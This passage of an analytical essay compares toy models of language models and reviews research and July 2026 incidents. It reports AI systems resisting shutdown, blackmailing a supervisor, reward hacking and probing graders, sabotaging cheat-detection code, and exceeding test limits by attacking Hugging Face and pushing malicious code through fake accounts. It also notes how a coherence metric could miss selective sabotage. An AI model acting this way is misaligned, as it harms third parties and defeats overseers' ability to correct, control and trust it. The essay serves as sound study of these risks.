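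Marks and colleagues are too quick to excuse other awkward cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by saying it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a character and failing, like an actor given contradictory directions. That may be true, but the same excuse could be made for any behaviour that doesn't look human, so such cases can't confirm their theory either.

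Reward and character can also shape a model's behaviour together. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward explains why the model cheated, but the simulator picture is needed to explain why learning to cheat led to other misbehaviour.

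Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which checking the characters for dishonesty would not reveal that the user was deceived. A model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers reward it for answering questions well but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, an inspector would find neither character dishonest, because Bob truly doesn't know who won and Alice never gets the question.

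## The agent: the argument that a capable model will pursue fixed goals

Most of the arguments so far are reassuring, but people have mostly used the agent picture, which is older than any chatbot, to argue that capable AI will be dangerous. In this picture, the goals belong to the system itself rather than to characters in its text. How much danger follows depends on what "agent" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

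### Three meanings of "agent"

In the weakest sense, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and acts again. Software companies often mean only this when they sell "AI agents". A thermostat meets this definition, and so does any language model with tools and a program that feeds the results back to it.

In a stronger sense, an agent is a goal-directed system, one that chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and changes them when circumstances change. If somebody renames a folder, a script that copies it every night stops working, but a goal-directed system searches for the folder under its new name. Such a system may still have its goal only for as long as the task lasts.

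In the strongest sense, an agent maximises expected utility. It assigns every possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and takes whichever action a has the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose a system assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being switched off first. If it does nothing, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody switches it off, so its expected utility is 5. If it disables the switch, that chance drops to 10 per cent and its expected utility rises to 9. A maximiser therefore disables the switch. But if the utility function also subtracts 20 for disabling a switch without permission, the expected utility of disabling it is −11, and the maximiser leaves it alone. Both systems maximise expected utility, so knowing that a system does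 this isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition, transitivity, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A trader who instead prefers C to A will pay a small fee to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with the original item and less money. Many people in AI safety concluded that a capable system would lose such inconsistencies and come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser.

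### Whether a tool stays a tool

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether developers had to build agents. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could be a tool in the same way. Critics answered that a plan too complicated for a person to check can be dangerous even when that person carries it out.

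The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool has to wait for a person at every step, so an agent will usually outperform it. An agent can also choose which data to examine and which calculations to run, which should help it learn. Even if tools were safer, competition would push companies to turn them into agents.

GPT-3 could write, translate and do short sums without acting on anything, so ability alone doesn't produce an agent. But companies turned language models into agents once they could, which is why Noah Smith's argument that chatbots only talk failed. Commercial pressure favours agents only in the first two senses. Customers will pay for a system that finishes the job when the usual method fails, but not for one that is still pursuing last week's job. A lasting goal would have to come from another source, such as a side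 effect of training.

### From useful means to resistance

The classic argument for alarm goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that some things help with nearly any goal. A robot can't fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off, and money is useful both for curing diseases and for collecting stamps. Theorists call such things instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them as a means to something else. The idea that very different goals lead to the same means is known as instrumental convergence. The argument goes like this:

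1. A capable system has goals that stay the same from one situation to the next.
2. More resources and continued operation help to achieve most goals.
3. So a capable system will try to get resources and stay in operation.
4. People who want to correct it or switch it off are in its way, so it will resist them.

Yudkowsky treats instrumental convergence as settled. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he tells readers who can't see why it is true that they need a different introduction. The second step is indeed hard to deny, but it is a claim about means and ends, not about any particular system. The other steps need much more:

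| Step | What the system has to be |
|---|---|
| 1. It has stable goals | Goal-directed, with goals that outlast the task |
| 2. Resources and continued operation help | Nothing in particular |
| 3. It will pursue them | Goal-directed, and able to work out that they help |
| 4. It will resist correction | Close to a maximiser, with no strong preference for accepting correction |

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the gap between the second step and the last. A system may have many goals, and what helps with one may conflict with another. If it also values respecting people's wishes, resisting them may not be its best option overall, as in the example of the switch. The argument must also hold when the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe, which is the case that matters most. A catastrophe would ruin many goals too, so a system would then resist shutdown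 only if it cared little about human welfare or cared more about something else.

Thorstad calls these strong premises that don't follow from instrumental convergence. He is right, but the premises aren't far-fetched. People in AI safety worry about whether training will give a system the right values. His objection means they have to argue for that worry separately, because the usefulness of staying switched on doesn't justify it.

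The philosopher Elliott Thornley has made the argument mathematically precise. As Thorstad explains, Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley proves from six assumptions that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. Five of the assumptions are about choosing consistently and planning ahead. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. The penalty of 20 for disabling the switch violates this assumption. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, because its preferences depend on whether somebody has given an order.

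The argument often shifts from the weakest sense of "agent" to the strongest. A company announces an agent, meaning a model that runs commands in a loop. A reader recalls from theory that agents maximise utility and that maximisers resist shutdown, and concludes that the product will resist shutdown. But the announcement is no evidence that the model has a fixed utility function.

### Understanding what people want, and caring about it

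Some critics say the agent picture led people to expect machines that take instructions too literally. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be far from the centre of the building, and an explosion throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has an enchanted broom fill a cauldron and the room floods. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

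Today's assistants rarely behave like the broom when given everyday requests. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers should therefore accept that getting AI to do what people want is easier than they expected. He stresses that they never thought AI would fail to understand human values. But to build a safe maximiser, somebody also has to supply a utility function that captures those values, a step between the AI understanding them and caring about them. MIRI presented this step as hard, and Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett argues that GPT-4 can already tell people which outcomes are good nearly as reliably as an average person, so a later model could serve as that function.

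MIRI's side replies that the main difficulty was never getting a system to predict human values, but getting it to care about them. Yudkowsky has added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people misrepresent it as proof that he expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human values. He points out that the device in the story isn't an AI, and writes that he meant to show the complexity of what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

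The old texts support part of each account. In a technical agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI's researchers wrote that it isn't enough for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals. They compared it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives. So MIRI was already worried that a system could understand the intended goals without caring about them. But in the same agenda they also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in a form that a machine can read. Soares's broom, too, follows its objective and goes wrong because Mickey left things out of it. Barnett is right that MIRI also worried about how to specify goals, and language models have made that worry less serious.

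The clearest failed forecast was about when models would understand language. In 2010, someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Models learned to handle English years before they could do most other things people do. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect this so early. Barnett suspects that they thought language understanding would arrive too late to help with safety.

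A weakness of Barnett's proposal is that a model that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person might still approve of some bizarre outcome that nobody wants, and a powerful maximiser would be good at finding such outcomes. MIRI's reply makes the theory very hard to test on a chatbot, because if good behaviour shows only that a system understands people, no amount of it can show that the system cares. A better test is whether a system still does what people want when it could score higher by doing something else.

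### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of the strongest kind of agent. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

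P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula described larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

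Some of the utilities were disturbing. In GPT-4o's, one Japanese life seemed to be worth about ten American lives. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, which looks like the resistance to correction in the classic argument. But Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The finding about lives depends on how the question is asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the same kind of comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", it chose the midpoint every time. In separate tests on five models, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed the results by more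 than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

This result shows that two reasonable ways of asking GPT-4o lead to two different utility functions. It doesn't show that the model has none, because valuing all lives equally is consistent. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny a bias when asked about it directly. Their forced choices could then be revealing a preference that the neutral answer hides. Testing this requires checking whether the preference affects what the model does.

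Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and a ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94 per cent of the rest. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

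The work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models could have done better work, as shown by a plain appeal to try hard, which won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against the same prompt without it. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, and it won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against a version with no sponsor. So consequences sometimes affect how well a model works, but the model's ranking of outcomes didn't predict when. The rankings predict answers to further questions about choices, but a maximiser's utility function would predict much more.

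Measuring utility in money also has problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If that person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both cost the same, the person should become indifferent between them once the second is $50 cheaper. The models' answers to these two kinds of question differed by large amounts, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about their own, but it is a reason not to infer a utility function from only one kind of question.

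### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A maximiser with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and a mean squared error of 16. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, a variance of 16 and the same error. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by this error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

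The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

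The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a ratio doesn't measure danger. A model that rarely makes errors could have very high error-incoherence because those few errors are random, and still be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal. He also notes that larger Gemma3 models' errors were more consistent in four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured, and agreed that some of their writing overstated what it meant for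 superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The measure would also misclassify deliberate, occasional sabotage. Suppose a model deliberately ruins one in ten attempts at the same task and does the other nine perfectly. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The measure would class 90 per cent of the model's error as random, although every failure was deliberate. So the study gives some reason to doubt that current models steadily pursue wrong goals on long tasks, but it can't rule out a model that pursues them selectively.

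The results also don't mean that models lose track of long tasks in general. The time horizons METR measured grew because models got better at keeping to one purpose through many steps. That makes them more goal-directed within a task, which is different from carrying a goal from one task to the next.

### Switching a model off

Experiments on shutdown test the last step of the classic argument directly. In a study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok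 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction to follow, since the user had also asked for the maths. They report their rerun in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version:

| Version | Gemini went straight to the shutdown |
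|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow it | 84% |
| Told that it takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent makes Gemini look worse than it was, because the team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to save its answers first. Sometimes Gemini had stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The third version changed two things at once, so it isn't clear how much each change helped.

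The last row is the strongest evidence against a wish to survive, because a system with a lasting goal would still have a reason to stay switched on after finishing one task. But Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the version with a plain advance instruction, this happened in 89 per cent of the runs where it didn't comply. A model that doesn't believe it will be shut down has little reason to protect itself. Also, even zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million. Google DeepMind's team don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they see the behaviour mainly as a risk of accidents.

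In the comments, one reader argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. He thought the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish, which is instrumental convergence, and that for now they simply give more weight to instructions. Developers can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and he expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. A team member replied that the results needed only a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. The reader answered that a general version would be the same reasoning applied to more situations.

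They agree about what happened, and the result supports the agent picture in its second sense, because the maths task alone gave the models a reason to avoid being switched off. The experiment doesn't support the claim that the models have a fixed goal that overrides what people say, since a few sentences in the prompt removed nearly all the resistance. It also doesn't settle whether more training will make the narrow reasoning general, as the reader expects.

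Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in Palisade's test and that most of the 13 models showed little sign of resistance. But he also describes an experiment in which a model did something plainly harmful to avoid shutdown. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that such behavior is possible, but one invented scenario is weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

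Some models also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California on this "peer preservation", which became more common when models had information that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The classic argument predicts this behavior only if the other model is useful for the first one's goal. The simulator picture explains it more easily, since human writing contains many examples of people protecting their companions.

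An exaggerated fear of shutdown resistance also does harm. Thorstad argues that the proposed technical solutions make models perform considerably worse, so developers need to know how common resistance is before they decide whether to adopt those solutions.

### Gaming the score

The agent picture was most accurate about systems trained to get a high score. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. People in AI safety had already warned about such behaviour, known as reward hacking, and many expected it to continue as systems became more capable.

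This behaviour did continue in language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which o3 had to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the grading program had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it said no all ten times. This is the test that the dispute over understanding and caring needed, since the model knew what people wanted but did something else because it scored better.

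None of the other four toy models gives us a reason to expect cheating wherever the scoring has a gap. We would expect autocomplete to write a familiar-looking program, a database to return a stored one, and a compressed internet to produce a blurred copy of one. A simulator could play a character who cheats, but we would have no reason to expect the cheating to follow the gaps in the scoring.

Hägele and colleagues also expect reward hacking to become relatively more important. They divide bias into the model's consistent departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers meant. If more capable models make fewer random errors and follow their objective more closely, most of the remaining error will come from the objective itself. Better training towards a bad objective then makes the problem worse, as it did for the boat.

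Reward hacking doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. A model may cheat on a thousand separate tests because training rewarded high scores, without pursuing anything from one test to the next. The classic argument depends on much more than this, but a system with tools can still do serious damage within a single task, as agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

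## What each toy model says about the agent break-ins of July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a good case for comparing all five toy models because investigators from outside OpenAI read the agents' own records. Later the same month, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer during a test by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. AISI then ran follow-up experiments. Here, words such as "wanted" and "believed" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning as they worked.

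### What happened

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were told that any other route would count as a failure. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, an unintended flaw in the design. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

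OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and files, and they exchanged more than 70,000 between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. Handing it in would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded, wrongly, that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got the data improperly. So they tried to find out how the grading worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find information about the grader.

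The investigators sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 sought to help other agents. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

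The figure of 97 is uncertain because three investigators had six days with records far too long to read in full. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the records and didn't have time to check carefully how it sorted motives. About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same model, and METR suspects that it judged them too charitably. Nearly all the others ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident doesn't represent how commercial chatbots behave.

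In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The code was never accepted, and AISI (2026) says nobody came to harm.

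### Forecasts from before July

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those people rated that outcome as having been more likely than the others did. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had spent years forecasting AI progress and still titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone now says that their toy model made the attack obvious, it is fair to ask whether they wrote down that prediction before the attack.

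| Toy model | What it would have led people to expect | What it explains only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Plausible-looking solutions that fail, and no project lasting several days | The excited tone of the agents' reasoning |
| Lookup database | Familiar techniques, and no progress where nobody has published an answer | How quickly agents used a published paper to produce the hidden data |
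| Compressed internet | Attacks no better than those people have described | Why the messages came to resemble an online forum, with mailboxes and vetoes |
| Simulator | Behaviour that suits the part, here a contestant in a hacking competition | Why agents wrote about their "peers" and the "collective" |
| Agent | Attempts to get more access and to cheat on the score | Cooperation, if the agents shared a goal |

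The middle column is a reconstruction, so hindsight may have biased it too. Forecasts published before the break-ins varied in accuracy. Noah Smith argued in 2023 that chatbots only talk, which would have given readers no warning except through the exception he allowed for systems built to act on other software. Shanahan and colleagues warned the same year that a chatbot might play the fictional AI that attacks people to save itself. OpenAI's agents did attack, but not to save themselves, and some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others.

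People who think in terms of agents had the best record. They had warned about reward hacking for a decade, and in May 2026 METR reported that agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. That is close to what happened in July, though METR didn't mention hundreds of agents working together.

Hägele and colleagues suggested earlier in 2026 that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The attack fits this badly in one respect, because the agents made the same mistake so consistently. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. But they were reading each other's messages, so their decisions weren't independent, and many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help. The attack seems to fit better with the same researchers'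 expectation that reward hacking would become relatively more important.

One of the most useful warnings didn't depend on a toy model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, available by May 2026, pointed out that Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only after it began using the model internally. Long runs on a network were hard to test in a short time beforehand. Readers could learn this from Anthropic's documents without deciding whether the model was a simulator or an agent.

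In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The July break-ins were a different kind of misbehaviour, so that result still stands, but they contradict any reading of it as showing that models generally stay within their limits.

### The details that don't fit

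The autocomplete model is hard to reconcile with the agents' decision to withhold the right answer. They withheld it because of how they expected a grader to react to the way they had got it. The check they feared did not exist, so they were responding to their own picture of the grader, which a system that only links recent words to the next one does not have.

The lookup database model can't easily explain the agents' experiments, because a lookup table can't obtain an entry it lacks. No text described how OpenAI ran its grader, so some agents arranged for clues about it to reach the others after their own runs were over, and at least one of these attempts worked.

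If the agents were a blurred copy of human writing, we would expect some of them to have reported the break-in, because the web is full of bug reports, security warnings and stories about whistleblowers. But hardly any agent considered reporting it, and those that did wrote that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead. The incident is a weak test of the claim that a copy can't exceed its original, since a large team of skilled people could presumably have done what the agents did.

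The agent picture fits much of the behaviour. One agent dropped a risky experiment because of its expected effect, estimating a less than 5 per cent chance that it would help the agent and perhaps a 20 per cent chance that it would ruin its run. But an agent that cared only about its own score would let others take the risks and then use their results, and METR noticed no free-riding of this kind. Some agents gave up their own chances at the group's request. Many of these thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, but one with a very large budget left also agreed to "sacrifice" its run after others pressed it.

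A defender can say that the agents' real goal was for all of them to pass. This would explain the sacrifices, but nobody had specified that goal in advance. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that training alone may explain the sacrifices.

The evidence also fits poorly with the strongest version of the agent picture, in which the agent has a lasting goal that people threaten. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed small tests of it, but they were trying to fool the automatic grader. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, although they admit they could have missed cleverer attempts.

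The simulator picture has the opposite problem. It fits nearly any behaviour, because once we know what an agent did, we can always name a character who would have done it. We can say that an agent that gives up its run is playing a loyal comrade, one that attacks a company is playing a ruthless competitor, and one that refuses is playing an honest assistant. The test of Mythos 5 is more useful, because one version of the role-play explanation makes a prediction that could fail.

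### Whether Mythos 5 took it for a game

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" who were part of the exercise. In August, AISI wasn't yet sure "to what extent" the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. If the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character, evidence that he was real should have stopped it.

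Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another program imitated the internet so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

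After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. The simplest role-play explanation therefore fails, because the model kept attacking even after its answers about the victim changed.

A subtler version is still possible, in which a direct question brings out the honest Assistant and a half-finished break-in brings out a contestant who wants to win. The researchers suggest something similar without referring to characters. They think the model's training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

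The simple explanation is more plausible for four other incidents, in tests run by an outside partner, because there Claude at least had a reason to think that nothing was real. Anthropic reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The rule had a large effect, although facts about harm had made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that the model has a fixed goal that overrides instructions. But it doesn't make the rule a safe control, because with so few samples the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

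Mythos 5 attacked in every replay, but each replay began when it was already about to attack. The result therefore measures how hard the model was to stop rather than how often it starts an attack. In the original test, it went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

The researchers also think the model's reasoning was "motivated", in that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project included instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found were for the maintainer being simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person and bad arguments were likely to support the false conclusion anyway. Their comparison with other models is more convincing, because Mythos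 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tried eight models on 100 invented scenarios, counting how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Company | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
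| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

None of the five toy models can explain this spread, from zero to 60 per cent. Each describes language models in general, and all eight of these are language models with post-training, tools and a loop. The spread comes from details that the toy models leave out.

Part of the spread may come from the test itself. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were made up. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may be behaving well because they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

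### How commentators read the events

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) treats the agents as ordinary software run by reckless firms. He describes frightened researchers whose company's "automatic hacking software" had done what it was programmed to do, and he blames unethical managers and regulators who no longer function. His claim that the software did what it was programmed to do doesn't match what happened at OpenAI, where the instructions limited agents to one route into one practice program.

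Bode's complaint about managers has much better support. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage in the software they were misusing. OpenAI investigated, replaced that software with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day. One can hold OpenAI responsible for this without taking a view on what a language model is.

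The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also attributes the attacks to people, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies". AISI partly agrees. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes its admission that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". But Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of its 43 runs, so the set-up did not make the attacks inevitable.

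Other writers describe machines with aims of their own. Tech Times UK's headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) suggests cruelty. It fits the finding that information about the victim made no difference, but a merciless attacker would be unlikely to stop because of one added section in a summary, as Mythos 5 usually did. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation, 2026) describes agents "escaping their supposed human masters". "Escaping" suggests that the agents wanted freedom, but the records show them trying to pass a test. Futrelle also wrote that AI agents can't feel excitement and only act as though they do, which is closer to the simulator picture.

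Futrelle quotes Cotra's much stronger judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was comparing it with earlier hacks, and part of her concern is that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better. Agents could do that without having a lasting goal, but they would have to start hiding from people, which these agents rarely tried to do.

Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The term describes the behaviour accurately, because the fake accounts were meant to make a real person believe something false, whatever was going on inside the model. Salvaggio, who thinks stories about scheming models take the blame off their designers, might still dislike a company using a moral term for its own product.

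### Whether the metaphor changes people's minds

Salvaggio's worry is partly a claim about readers, and psychologists have tested similar claims. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that described crime in an invented city as either a "beast" or a "virus", and asked what the city should do. Nearly three quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read about a virus. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments that included a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement in every version.

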